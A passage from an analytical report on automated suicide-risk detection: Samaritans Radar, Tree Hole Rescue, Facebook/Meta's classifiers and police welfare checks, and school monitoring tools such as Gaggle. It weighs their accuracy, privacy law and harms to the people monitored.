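Radar tracked everyone a subscriber followed, so a few subscribers could expose a very large number of people to monitoring. Engadget's *Why Samaritans' app to spot depressed tweets does more harm than good* (2014) reports that by 2 November about 3,000 people had activated Radar, which was tracking some 1.64 million accounts, or nearly 550 per subscriber.

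The launch statement gave no accuracy figure. Digiday (2014), citing The Register, reported that only 4% of flagged tweets were genuine, which would mean 24 false alarms for every correct alert. A reader's comment on a blog mentioned a media report that 10 of the 258 accounts flagged on the first day belonged to suicidal people, which is also about 4%. Neither source explains who judged the alerts or how, so the figure is weak evidence, though it is plausible for a keyword list. *Yes, Samaritans, the law does apply to you* (The Register, 2014) reports that a made-up tweet easily set off a false alarm.

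The most serious objection was that even correct alerts could do harm. *Samaritans Radar* (Baines, 2014) quotes a former Samaritans volunteer who asked what would happen if someone's stalker was among their followers. Radar would email the stalker when the victim was at their most vulnerable. More accurate alerts would also have been more useful to a stalker, so a better classifier would not have solved this problem.

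Critics also warned of a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful speech because they expect to be watched or punished. In a petition to Twitter, *Shut down Samaritans Radar*, Short (2014) wrote that many people were already censoring their tweets or planning to leave, and that some had become less willing to phone the helpline. These reports came from opponents of the app, and nobody measured how many people changed their behaviour. But anyone who did stop posting would have lost support from friends, and Radar could no longer have detected them.

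Samaritans replied that the tweets were public, and told The Register that the app skipped private accounts and showed subscribers only tweets they could already see. Joe Ferns, the charity's policy director, compared Radar to an automated search and said people who objected could make their accounts private. The charity also let people ask for their accounts to be excluded. To use either option, people had to know about Radar, and making an account private would cut them off from strangers who might have offered support.

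On 7 November, Samaritans suspended the app. In the announcement, Ferns (2014) cited serious concerns from people with mental health conditions and apologised for any distress. The charity closed Radar permanently in March 2015 and deleted its data.

### The regulator's view

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, sent Samaritans its assessment in a December 2014 letter. Baines, a data protection specialist, obtained the letter through a freedom of information request and published it in *ICO: Samaritans Radar failed to comply with Data Protection Act* (2015).

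Samaritans had argued that it was not the "data controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data and is legally responsible for it. Baines had already objected, in *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar* (2014), that if Samaritans were not the controller, the app's users would have all the legal duties. The ICO decided that Samaritans was a controller because it had determined why and how the data was processed. The ICO also thought that some flagged tweets very likely contained information about the author's mental health, which the law protected more strictly than ordinary personal data.

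The ICO's view was that organisations had to use even publicly visible information fairly, and that people were unlikely to expect certain words in a tweet to trigger an email from Samaritans about their state of mind. The ICO also questioned whether a system with a 4% success rate could be fair. On this view, whether monitoring is lawful depends partly on its accuracy.

The ICO concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was "unlikely to be compliant with the Data Protection Act". The charity had already withdrawn the app, and no court tested the regulator's opinion. The ICO also noted that it had received no complaints indicating that anyone had suffered damage and distress.

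### How Tree Hole Rescue works

On Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, a "tree hole" is a place where people confide their feelings. Some tree holes are the accounts of users who died by suicide, where other people in distress keep leaving comments. The largest belonged to a young woman known as Zou Fan, who died in 2012. *A Suicide Monitoring and Crisis Intervention Strategy Based on Knowledge Graph Technology* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2021) reports that 350,000 users had left more than two million comments there. Huang Zhisheng, an artificial intelligence researcher in Amsterdam, developed a program that analyses these comments around the clock and sends reports to volunteers.

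Radar flagged a post if it contained a listed phrase. The original Tree Hole Rescue program used hand-written rules and a knowledge graph, a structured collection of concepts, such as suicide plans, times, places and wishes, and the relations between them. To assign level 8 on the project's scale of 0 to 10, for example, the program looked for both a suicide plan and a future time in the same comment, and checked that the text did not negate them.

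| Level | What the comment expresses | Messages flagged, November 2018 to May 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Suicide may be in progress | 0 |
| 9 | Method decided, suicide may happen soon | 300 |
| 8 | Suicide planned, date roughly decided | 48 |
| 7 | Method decided, date unknown | 4,225 |
| 6 | Suicide planned, date unknown | 1,193 |
| 4–5 | Wish to die, but no known method | Below the threshold |
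| 1–3 | Emotional pain, but no wish to die | Below the threshold |
| 0 | No emotional pain | Below the threshold |

Volunteers choose people from the reports and assess their risk through private messages. If they judge it below level 8, they offer counselling and try to keep in touch. At level 8 or above, they also use the person's online activity to find and warn family and friends, while the program checks for further comments. If the person doesn't reply and there is strong evidence of danger, volunteers ask the police to intervene.

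Yang and colleagues checked 16 days of reports covering 21,356 comments. The program had rated 163 of them level 6 or above, and 82% of these alerts were correct. This is far higher than the 4% attributed to Radar, probably because the program scans comments in a place where people go to talk about suicide and has a much higher threshold. The project itself judged whether each alert was correct, based on what the comment expressed. It checked only flagged comments, so the program's sensitivity is unknown, though Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it misses some high-risk messages.

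The project's researchers later trained a neural network for the same task. In *Distant Supervision for Mental Health Management in Social Media*, Fu, Song and colleagues (2021) report that it found 75% of high-risk comments and that 81% of its alerts were correct. But half of the 1,200 test comments were high-risk, whereas they say the real source produces several thousand comments a day, typically fewer than ten of them high-risk. With the same error rates, a day with 3,000 comments, ten of them high-risk, would produce about eight correct alerts and 536 false ones. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because an earlier version of the model classified nearly all the test comments as high-risk, which suggests that the low-risk ones were unusually hard to distinguish from the high-risk ones.

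### What the rescue counts can show

From July 2018 to December 2020, volunteers reported contacting 11,716 people, of whom 5,283 (45%) never replied. Yang and colleagues state that the project prevented 3,629 potential suicides, which is the sum of the three highest of the five outcome categories in the volunteers' reports. More than half of these people (1,969) had exchanged several rounds of messages with a volunteer, after which their suicidal mood eased. The other 1,660 were in categories for closer involvement, such as building trust or alerting relatives, employers or police.

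Each member of a rescue team fills in a form about their own work, so a person helped by three volunteers could be counted three times. The totals suggest this may have happened. Volunteers reported contacting 7,844 people between January 2019 and March 2020, but the program flagged only 3,236 users between November 2018 and May 2020, a longer period. Some of the difference could be people the volunteers found without the program.

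Even a perfect count wouldn't show how many deaths the project prevented, because nobody knows what would have happened without the messages. People often write at their worst moment, and many would feel better within days without help. Those who reply to a stranger may also be less determined to die than those who don't. To use two invented percentages, the project saved at most about 73 of the 3,629 people if 2% would otherwise have died, or about 726 if 20% would have. The project's data can't show which percentage is closer to the truth.

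To estimate the effect of the messages, researchers would need to compare suicide attempts and deaths among people who received one with those among similar people who didn't. But withholding help from someone with a suicide plan would be hard to justify. The volunteers could instead randomly assign people to one of two kinds of first message. This would show which kind works better, but not whether either is better than no message. Yang and colleagues concede that they don't know how many people at each risk level later attempted suicide or died.

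Shine's *Tree Hollow* later reported that the team had prevented more than 6,000 suicide attempts and saved at least 3,000 lives. The same objections apply to these larger numbers.

Individual accounts suggest that some people welcome the contact. The South China Morning Post describes a man in his late twenties, living alone in a small town, who was moved when a stranger from the project asked if he was OK, and who later became friends with her. Others may have good reason to fear the project, especially its contact with relatives. Its rescue guidelines include strategies for people distressed by domestic violence or by problems related to homosexuality. A call to the family could alert an abuser or reveal a secret the person shared only under a pseudonym.

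### Whether public posts are fair game

Samaritans' defence of Radar has some force. Anyone could already read the tweets, and most people would want a friend to notice a call for help. TechRadar's *The Samaritans Radar debacle proved Twitter needs to better understand its users* points out that requiring permission to analyse tweets would severely limit the kinds of apps people could build.

But Radar didn't just display tweets; it also told the recipient that the author might be struggling. EDRi's *Samaritans RADAR monitors tweets* (2014) argues that this conclusion is new personal data of doubtful accuracy, which the author never agreed to let anyone produce or share. The ICO added that an email from a respected charity carries more weight than the original tweet. Radar also drew attention to posts that might otherwise have gone almost unnoticed, such as those sent at three in the morning,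 when the author may have been counting on most followers being asleep.

European law has since become more explicit about inferences. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, bars organisations from processing data about a person's health unless a listed exception applies. In 2022 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that the stricter protection for sensitive data also covers information that reveals something sensitive only indirectly, in that case a partner's name, from which a reader could deduce sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a depression score is health data even if the posts behind it never mention depression. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the court added that the protection applies whether or not the inferred information is correct, so it also covers false alarms.

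Two of the exceptions correspond to the defences Samaritans tried. One covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. It may well cover a tweet announcing a diagnosis of depression, but it is much harder to apply to a diagnosis that software infers from complaints about sleeping badly. The other allows processing to protect someone's life if that person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. This could justify helping someone who has lost consciousness, but hardly justifies continuously scanning 1.64 million people, nearly all of whom could give or refuse consent. Organisations can still rely on explicit consent, or on national laws that permit such processing with safeguards. Facebook excluded the European Union when it introduced its own suicide detection.

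Users' views depend on what happens to their posts. In focus groups that Mikal, Hurst and Conway ran in 2016, Twitter users were generally comfortable with researchers using public tweets to measure depression across a population. Radar, by contrast, singled out individuals and told other people about them. Even for research, most of the Twitter users Fiesler and Proferes surveyed in 2018 thought researchers should not use tweets without consent, though their answers varied with the circumstances. Neither study shows how people in a suicidal crisis would feel about a message from a volunteer.

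Consent would not resolve every objection. *A Taxonomy of Ethical Tensions in Inferring Mental Health States from Social Media* (2019), by Chancellor and colleagues, groups the problems into three areas: gaps in ethics committees' oversight of social media research, the validity of data and methods, and the implications for the people affected. Someone might agree to monitoring without knowing that most alerts are false or that a volunteer may phone their parents, so the operator would have to disclose both for consent to be meaningful.

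Short argued that Radar would be acceptable only if people opted in to having their own tweets analysed. They could then choose who received the alerts, which would exclude stalkers and abusive relatives. However, an opt-in system would miss more cases. If only one in twenty people at risk signed up, even a perfect classifier would miss the other 95%, and those who had told nobody about their suicidal thoughts might be the least likely to join.

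## Facebook's suicide detection and the police visits that follow

In 2017 Facebook began scanning posts, comments and live videos for signs of suicide risk, first in the United States and then in most other countries. It did not ask users to opt in, and they could avoid the scanning only by ceasing to post or deleting their accounts. Unlike Samaritans, Facebook could often work out where a user was and tell the police.

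### How the software scores a post

Facebook had relied on friends to report worrying posts, but they reported many suicidal posts too late or not at all. Its engineers first tried to detect these posts with a list of keywords. This was not enough, partly because the keywords also matched harmless complaints about homework (Facebook, 2018). The engineers then trained a classifier on posts that friends and family had reported, using Facebook reviewers' decisions as labels.

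An early version of Facebook's suicide detection model raised too many false alarms to be useful, according to Card (2018), in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*. Facebook had few suicidal posts to train it on and an almost unlimited supply of other posts, most of which had nothing to do with death. A model trained on that contrast can learn to treat "kill" and "die" as signs of danger, because posts about holidays and football rarely contain them. The team got better results from a smaller set of negative examples, made up of posts that users had reported as suicidal and reviewers had then cleared. Many of these were exaggerated complaints about things like homework. Phrases like "kill myself" now appeared in both suicidal and non-suicidal posts, so the model had to find other differences between them.

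Friends' replies were one such difference. Comments like "Are you OK?" and "Can I help?" suggest that friends are taking the post seriously, and they rarely appear under a complaint about homework. Facebook therefore built one text classifier for the post and another for its comments. Both were word-weight models that worked on chunks of text of varying length.

Facebook then fed both scores into a random forest, along with details such as the time of day, the day of the week and whether the author had posted on their own timeline or a friend's. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which makes an estimate by applying a series of yes-or-no tests. One tree might test whether the comment score is above 0.7 and then whether the post appeared between midnight and five in the morning, while another might start with the score of the post itself. The forest's score is the average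 of the trees' estimates. Facebook included the timing because, as Card notes, experts consider the early hours and Sundays common times for people to contemplate suicide.

The engineers later added neural networks that could recognise words with similar meanings. One of these networks scored each comment to pick out the most urgent cases. It was trained on posts that reviewers had passed on for a possible visit in person. Friends tended to write things like "Tell me where you are" under these posts and "Call anytime" under less urgent ones. The system used the highest comment score as well as the mean and several percentiles. If one comment out of 20 scores 0.95 and the rest score 0.05, the mean is below 0.1, but the highest score still reflects the one urgent comment.

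Comments are limited as evidence because they take time to arrive, and someone with few friends on the site may get none. That person's post has to reach the threshold on its wording alone, so the system may be weakest for people whom nobody else is watching. The system also looks for posts that express suicidal thoughts, but most of the at-risk Facebook users in the study by Ophir and colleagues seem to have written nothing explicit about suicide.

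### From a score to a call to the police

Facebook has said that a post with a "sufficiently high score" goes to its reviewers, but it has not published the threshold or explained exactly how it chose it. The engineering article describes two conflicting aims. The engineers wanted few false alarms to reach the reviewers, so that real cases would get help quickly. They also ran a mix of classifiers "to maximize recall", that is, to miss as few real cases as possible. If a high score from any one classifier is enough to send a post to the reviewers, the system catches more real cases, but the reviewers have to dismiss more false alarms. The reviewers' capacity probably limited how low Facebook could set the threshold.

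The software also sets the order in which reviewers see posts that users have reported. In the launch statement, *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, Rosen wrote that reports the software marked as urgent reached local authorities twice as quickly as others. This use is the easiest to defend because a user has already raised the alarm and a person will read the post anyway. The only harm from a wrong score is delay, though delay can matter a great deal in an emergency.

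A reviewer who thinks a post's author may be at risk can have Facebook show that person helpline numbers and suggestions for contacting a friend. If the danger seems imminent, the company may call local emergency services. Facebook told The New York Times that reviewers with experience in law enforcement and crisis response handled the most urgent cases, and that they called emergency services in only a minority of cases (*In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role*, 2018).

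The police call therefore has a second threshold, which depends on a reviewer's judgment. Facebook has not published the criteria for that either. Emily Cain, a company spokeswoman, said that Facebook preferred to offer help quickly when in doubt. That policy suits a helpline message, but Zuromski and colleagues noted that a developer may want to hold back when in doubt about a welfare check.

### What Facebook has published about the results

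Rosen reported more than 100 welfare checks in one month of 2017 that began with Facebook's own detection. In September 2018, Card put the total since the previous year at over 1,000. Two months later, Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, said the company had made 3,500 reports to emergency responders in the past year. That is about ten a day, excluding Europe and cases that began with a report from another user, according to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk*. The jump from Card's figure to Davis's is odd, unless "over 1,000" was out of date or the two figures covered different things.

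In *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), Meta (the company's name since 2021) reports over 19,000 referrals to emergency services worldwide in 2025, or about 52 a day. This figure seems to cover all posts found by software or users, so it can't be compared directly with the 3,500.

The 3,500 reports measure only how often Facebook contacted responders, though Davis presented them as a sign of how well the technology was working. A system that sent police to randomly chosen addresses could produce the same number. The useful figure would be the share of visits at which police found somebody in danger, but Facebook declined to give its accuracy rate. It also told The New York Times that it doesn't follow up on what happens after it calls the police, and gave privacy as the reason. The company may therefore not know how many of its calls were correct, or whether the people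 visited were better or worse off afterwards.

The lack of outcome data also affects the classifier. Mason Marks, a doctor, legal scholar and persistent critic of the system, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* that Facebook trains its software on proxy labels. Medical researchers can check whether a patient later attempted suicide, but Facebook relies on users' reports and reviewers' decisions. If reviewers routinely misread a certain kind of post, nothing in the process corrects them, and the next version of the classifier learns the same mistake.

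Davis replied that releasing too many details might let people "play games with the system". That is some reason to withhold the exact signals, since a person who wanted to hide a plan could avoid them. It is a much weaker reason to withhold accuracy figures, because knowing that, say, 40% of police visits had found a person in danger wouldn't help anyone evade the classifier.

Marks (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Based Suicide Prediction*, compares Facebook's system with suicide prediction in American medicine. Medical developers must follow laws on patient privacy and research with human subjects, and they publish their methods in journals, whereas a social media company can keep its methods as trade secrets. Marks argues that the software and the police calls together amount to practising medicine, so government agencies should require evidence that they are safe and effective. Cain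 denied that the programme was health screening, and Facebook has since added notices to its older articles saying that the algorithms are not intended to diagnose or treat any condition.

Marks is right that Facebook should have to produce evidence, whatever the right legal category. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs health care for former American soldiers, uses software to search medical records for patients at high risk and offers them appointments. It has compared deaths among veterans in its programme with deaths among other veterans, and preliminary results showed fewer among those in the programme. The comparison may be biased, since veterans who take part may differ from those who don't, but Facebook has published nothing similar about its much more forceful intervention.

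### When the police arrive

The New York Times obtained four police reports about Facebook's calls. In Ohio, a woman had posted that she was walking home and would kill herself when she got there. When an officer found her, she denied having suicidal thoughts. The officer still believed she might harm herself and told her she had to go to hospital, either voluntarily or in custody. He drove her there for a psychiatric evaluation.

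It isn't clear whether this was a false alarm. The post stated an intention to die, so Facebook had good grounds to flag it, and people in real danger sometimes deny it to a police officer. But if the woman was telling the truth, she lost her freedom for part of a day because of something she wrote. Once Facebook had called, she could do little to prove she was safe.

The other three reports concern suicide attempts streamed on Facebook Live. In Rock Hill, South Carolina, Facebook gave police the coordinates of a man's phone, and officers found him and took him to hospital. In Mashpee, Massachusetts, police learned of a man's live stream from a neighbouring department shortly before 5:16 a.m. He had no pulse when they reached him. Facebook did not call until 6:09. In Macon, Georgia, officers had already found a teenager, who survived, when Facebook called. Four reports are far too few to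 estimate how often Facebook succeeds, and the two late calls date from 2017, when the system was new.

The Rock Hill case also shows that Facebook may help more by locating people than by detecting risk. Two people had already phoned the police that night, but neither could say where the man was. A platform could give police a location when users report someone, without scanning everyone's posts. However, Mosseri (2020), in *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe*, reports that software detected more than 80% of the American accounts that Facebook referred to local organisations and emergency services between August and October 2020. Without the software, friends might have reported some of these accounts later, but probably not all, and not always in time.

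Marks also warns of warrantless home searches, involuntary treatment, violent confrontations with police, and an increased risk of suicide. Other mental health experts told The New York Times that a call could lead to an arrest or a shooting. None of the four reports describes a shooting, and without outcome data nobody can say how often a visit ends badly. But American police are usually armed, and some people in a suicidal crisis are too, so even a small risk per visit matters when a company makes thousands of calls a year.

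Marks also warns that people who fear a police visit may stop talking frankly about suicide. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told MPR News he worries that society will first accept such monitoring for something everyone agrees is terrible, such as suicide or terrorism, and then extend it to more and more things. Facebook was already experimenting with software to detect inappropriate contact between adults and minors.

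Some suicide prevention experts thought the benefits were worth it. John Draper, who directed America's National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, praised Facebook for being "way ahead of the pack", though the organisation running the Lifeline had received money from the company. Techdirt's *The Internet Giant's Dilemma* (2019) argues that Facebook would have faced criticism whatever it did, since people would have accused it of enabling suicides if it had done nothing.

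That is probably true, but a duty to do something doesn't settle what to do. *AI, Suicide Prevention and the Limits of Beneficence* (Halsband and Heinrichs, 2022) uses two hypothetical cases to examine the question. Alice, crossing a deserted bridge, sees Bob about to jump, and she clearly ought to talk to him. Dave runs a bridge maintenance company whose cameras show Carol climbing over a railing. To help reliably, he would have to pay staff to watch the cameras and respond, which is more than most people would demand of a private company. Halsband and Heinrichs conclude that Facebook has no obligation to run its system and earns no special moral credit for doing so, but that companies can play an important role if they follow rules based on beneficence and respect for autonomy.

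One of their conditions for a duty to rescue is that the action will probably prevent the harm. Alice can see whether Bob climbs back over the railing, but Facebook doesn't find out what happens after it calls the police, so it has little basis for claiming that its calls meet this condition.

Researchers also disagree about whether more monitoring would improve the system. In 2019, Ian Barnett and John Torous proposed tracking each user's risk over time, so that the software could compare people with their own past behaviour instead of with everyone else's. Facebook said it scored content, not people, and that it deleted scores within 30 days if they were too low to merit review. Marks objected that the proposed system would need a lasting mental health profile of every user, that it would rely on the same poor labels, and that it would miss people who act on impulse without warning in their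 earlier posts. He would limit monitoring to narrow circumstances such as live-streamed attempts. The evidence of danger is strongest in those cases, though the Mashpee case shows that Facebook also has to act quickly.

### Why Facebook held back in the European Union

Facebook left the European Union out of its 2017 launch. The company said in *Taking More Steps To Keep The People Who Use Instagram Safe* (2019) that it wanted to bring the technology to Europe but faced "important legal considerations under EU law". That law gives special protection to health data, including health information that software infers (see the previous section).

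Early in 2019, Facebook told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU, that it planned to use software to monitor users' posts and interactions and pass the details of people at risk to police and voluntary groups. According to The Journal's *DPC paused Facebook's plan to expand its suicide and self-harm prevention tools*, the regulator questioned the plan's lawful basis and its safeguards for sensitive data. It advised Facebook to consult European public health authorities first. The commissioner, Helen Dixon, told Newstalk that the company had not yet done so. Facebook accepted the advice and put the plan on hold, so no court has ruled on whether the plan was legal.

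In November 2020, Facebook introduced part of the system in the EU. The software could make posts about suicide or self-harm less visible if they probably broke the rules, and delete them if its confidence was very high. But it could not send them to a human reviewer who might have offered help. Deleting a post also prevented friends from seeing it and responding.

Emer Higgins, an Irish member of parliament, objected to the block, saying the feature could save lives. In Fine Gael's *Higgins calls for greater balance between user mental health and privacy rights*, she argued that protection should take priority over privacy in such cases, especially for children. Evidence that the police visits work would strengthen her argument, and a health authority would presumably have asked for it too.

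In April 2022, after discussions with the UK's health department and data protection regulator, Meta began sending posts detected in the UK to reviewers. The regulator had earlier criticised Samaritans Radar. The UK had by then left the EU, which was the only place where Meta still could not send detected posts to reviewers.

### Uttar Pradesh

Since 2022, Meta has sent alerts to the police in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state. Srivastava (2026), in *Meta Flagged A Suicide Post. Police Had Minutes To Save The Man*, describes how the police respond. The alert reaches a police social media centre in Lucknow, which usually gets a phone number linked to the account. Officers look up who registered the number, trace the phone's live location and pass the details to the local police, who aim to arrive within 15 minutes.

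Some of these visits very probably save lives. At 8:12 p.m. on 24 November 2026, Meta alerted the centre to an Instagram post by a 19-year-old in Ghaziabad. The Telugu-language newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026) reports that officers reached him within eight minutes, found him unconscious and bleeding, and took him to hospital, where he survived.

The police regularly announce how many lives they have saved through the scheme since 1 January 2023. The figures below come from Lokmat Times, NDTV's *UP Police Foils 22-Year-Old's Suicide Attempt Following Alert From Meta*, The Tribune and Andhrajyothy, in that order.

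| Counted up to | Lives saved, according to police | Average per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2024 | 457 | 0.9 |
| 20 January 2026 | 1,915 | 2.5 |
| 31 May 2026 | 3,011 | 8.4 |
| 10 November 2026 | 4,237 | 7.5 |

The daily average more than tripled in early 2026. Suicide attempts very probably didn't rise that fast, so Meta probably sent many more alerts, or the police began counting more generously. Meta may have lowered its threshold for sending alerts, but it doesn't disclose how it sets thresholds or how well its software works in different Indian languages.

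For the first period, the police also reported nearly 740 alerts, so they were claiming to have saved a life in about 62% of cases. In others they could not reach the person because the location was unclear or crowded, the phone was off or the case came from another state. The head of the social media centre nevertheless told Srivastava that police had arrived in time in every case so far. Both statements can be true only if he left out the people they never found.

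It is also unclear whether the police count false alarms as lives saved. In Kanpur Dehat district, a college student posted a video of herself with tablets and switched off her phone. Officers went door to door with her photo, which alerted her neighbours. When they found her, she denied any suicidal intent and said she had wanted views. A constable said she hadn't even known the video was public. The police counselled her for more than an hour and warned her about police visits and scrutiny from neighbours.

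Correct alerts can expose people in the same way. In Unnao district, officers could not find a 19-year-old whose phone number was registered in someone else's name, so they showed his video to villagers until the village head helped identify the house. They arrived in time to stop him. Most people would accept that loss of privacy to save a life, but officers have to decide whether to expose someone before they know whether the danger is real.

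The officers generally have no training in counselling. One station chief, who had no official procedure to follow, told a young man about cricketers who had struggled early in their careers and asked his parents not to scold him. Samir Parikh, a psychiatrist who has worked with Meta, calls such conversations psychological first aid. He thinks they can help in a crisis, as long as the person can get expert care afterwards. India has fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 people, and in January 2026 the police were still discussing a plan with UNICEF to provide counsellors by phone. These accounts come almost entirely from the police, and more accounts from the people they visited would be useful.

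The Uttar Pradesh scheme weakens Facebook's argument that privacy prevents it from tracking outcomes, because police there already record whom they reached. If they published anonymous counts of the people who were injured, were about to act or denied any intention, outsiders could make a first estimate of how many of Meta's alerts are correct.

### Alerts to parents

Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) announced that Instagram would notify parents if their teenager repeatedly searched for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short time. The alerts started that year in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada and were available worldwide by August. They cover only families enrolled in Instagram's parental supervision, and both the parents and the teenager get advance notice that the alerts are coming.

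This system is much simpler than the one from 2017. The search terms it looks for include phrases suggesting that a teenager wants to harm themselves, but also the plain word "suicide", so a few searches for a school project could trigger an alert. Meta set the threshold at "a few searches", without giving the number, after analysing search behaviour and consulting its advisers on suicide and self-harm. The company acknowledges that it will sometimes alert parents without good reason, and that too many unnecessary alerts would make the alerts less useful overall.

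In April, Meta began showing supervising parents the topics their teenagers discuss with its chatbot, Meta AI, as Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) describes. In July it added alerts about chats that suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm. A separate AI system flags these chats, and a person reviews each one before Meta sends an alert. Meta alerts the parent even if the teenager's intention is ambiguous, so the review can remove clear mistakes but will let many doubtful cases through. By late October, the parental alerts covered Instagram, Facebook and Meta AI, according to Scripps News' *Meta now alerts parents when teens search for self-harm content* (2026).

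A low threshold is easier to justify for alerts to parents than for police visits. For most families, a false alarm means an awkward conversation, while a missed case could mean a death. But alerts can do more harm in some homes than in others, and they carry the same dangers as Tree Hole Rescue's calls to relatives. *Social Media Suicide Watch Privacy vs. Beneficence* warns that an alert can reach the wrong person, and gives the example of Conrad Roy, an American who died in 2014 after his girlfriend encouraged him to kill himself. Meta's software would have to recognise such situations from the conversation, and the company's announcement mentions no exception for them.

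Teenagers who know about the alerts may also take their questions to another chatbot. The alerts don't help teenagers whose parents haven't signed up, and these may include some of the most neglected. Android Central's *Meta gives parents a way to see what their teens are asking* reports that Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, objects more broadly to Meta's parental tools because they make parents responsible for safety instead of the platform. Meta announced the search alerts during two trials (Ortutay, 2026), so it had a reason to want good publicity. This is grounds for wanting independent evidence of the alerts' effects, though it doesn't make the alerts a bad idea.

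Meta also said in July that it was building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation with Meta AI suggests that an adult or teenager is at imminent risk of suicide. Unlike on Facebook, no friends are present in a private chat to write "Tell me where you are", so the software loses one of the strongest signals the 2017 system had. It does have much more of the person's own writing, and the chatbot could ask directly whether they are in danger, which might prevent some false alarms. Meta promised human review of every flagged chat before it alerts a parent. It did not say whether people would also review chats before it calls emergency services, or whether it would find out what happened to the people police visited.

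## School monitoring of students' posts and accounts

School officials can respond to an alert faster and more forcefully than Meta can, and within an hour they may have called the student out of class, phoned a parent or brought in the police. American schools have bought two kinds of software that produce such alerts. Social Sentinel scanned public social media for threatening or suicidal posts. Gaggle and its competitors scan what students write in school accounts and on school laptops, including emails, chats and unfinished documents. In a 2024 survey cited in The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*, 88% of teachers said their school used technology to track students' online activity.

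### Social Sentinel and campus protests

Gary Margolis, a former police chief at the University of Vermont, co-founded Social Sentinel after deciding that campuses needed a "digital beat cop". The software searched public posts for signs that people might harm themselves or others, and alerted the college. The Pulitzer Center's *Tracked* (2022), an investigation by The Dallas Morning News and journalists at the University of California, Berkeley, identified at least 37 colleges that had used the software since 2015. The contracts it describes cost between $12,750 and $24,500 a year. At least 52 Texas school districts had also adopted the software.

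Customers could also use the software to look for things other than danger, by adding their own search terms and, from 2015, by uploading a list of Twitter accounts to follow. In 2017, police at Kennesaw State University in Georgia used the service to track demonstrators before a senator's town hall meeting, and they used it for at least two other sets of protests. Police at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill used it in 2018 during demonstrations over a Confederate statue, and the university gave the reporters no documents showing any other use. The company also sent at least four colleges a paper on gathering intelligence about demonstrations, in which it promised insight into "the leaders or agitators".

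Navigate360 bought Social Sentinel in 2020 and later renamed the service. Navigate360's chief executive, J.P. Guilbault, said the service could not monitor protests. He declined to discuss events before the purchase, the period most of the documents date from. But the police chief of North Central Texas College, which was still a customer in 2022, told the reporters that "protests" was one of the buzzwords her college monitored.

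Protecting the demonstrators would have required limits on what customers may search for. A more accurate classifier would not have helped, because software that finds protesters when a college searches for them is working correctly. None of the colleges that answered the reporters had rules specifically governing the service.

There is little evidence that Social Sentinel prevented harm. The Texas police chief knew of only one alert about a potentially troubling situation, and her officers were already aware of the student, who was not in imminent danger. Chapel Hill's chancellor and its former police chief knew of no violence that the service had helped to prevent. The school district in Uvalde, Texas, where a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in May 2022, had also adopted it. The software could detect only warnings posted publicly, so the shooting doesn't prove that it failed.

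By 2019 the company was offering to scan students' private emails as well, which was already common in schools.

### How Gaggle's alerts reach a school

About 1,500 school districts use Gaggle to monitor some six million students, according to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press. Gaggle's competitors include GoGuardian, Securly and Lightspeed Alert.

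Gaggle's classifier scans what students type or search for on a school laptop or tablet at any hour, and what they do on their own devices while logged into a school account. If it detects possible bullying, self-harm, suicide risk or violence, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's reviewers, who alert the school if they think the problem might be serious and phone school officials if the danger seems imminent. In the rare cases when nobody answers, Gaggle may ask the police for a welfare check, as Facebook does for adults.

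School staff then decide what to do. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, told Bryan and Lurye about receiving three or four alerts a month, and said the district contacted parents immediately in about half the cases. Unlike a Facebook reviewer, the counsellor may already know the student and can talk to them before anyone calls the police.

These tools also collect text that students never meant anyone to read. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes a case at a Florida school that was testing Lightspeed Alert. Two students typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it. The software detected the message anyway, and the two "were taken away like five minutes later", according to a student who interviewed the teacher for the school newspaper.

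### How many alerts are wrong

The companies keep their false-alarm rates to themselves, so the public figures come from school districts.

| District | Period | Gaggle alerts | What is known about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 | Officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues |
| Polk County, Florida | 4 years | Nearly 500 | 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation |
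| Vancouver, Washington | 1 year | Alerts about nearly 2,200 students | About 10% of all students |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | 1 school year | Close to 1,000 | 281 for suicide and 168 for harassment |

Of these districts, only Lawrence has a known rate of baseless alerts, which Lurye calculated from records the district released. Gaggle's reviewers should already have removed the obvious mistakes, so the figure of almost two-thirds appears to be the error rate after one round of human review. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. One student, Natasha Torkzaban, said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". In a photography class, Gaggle flagged students' pictures as nudity and deleted them from their online storage, and the principal's office called the students in. Copies on some students' own devices showed that the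 software was wrong. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alarms.

The remaining third of alerts is a far higher share than the 0.9% on the imaginary platform in the first section, but the two figures measure different things. Lawrence officials judged whether an alert raised any issue worth their attention, and such issues are much more common than students at imminent risk of suicide.

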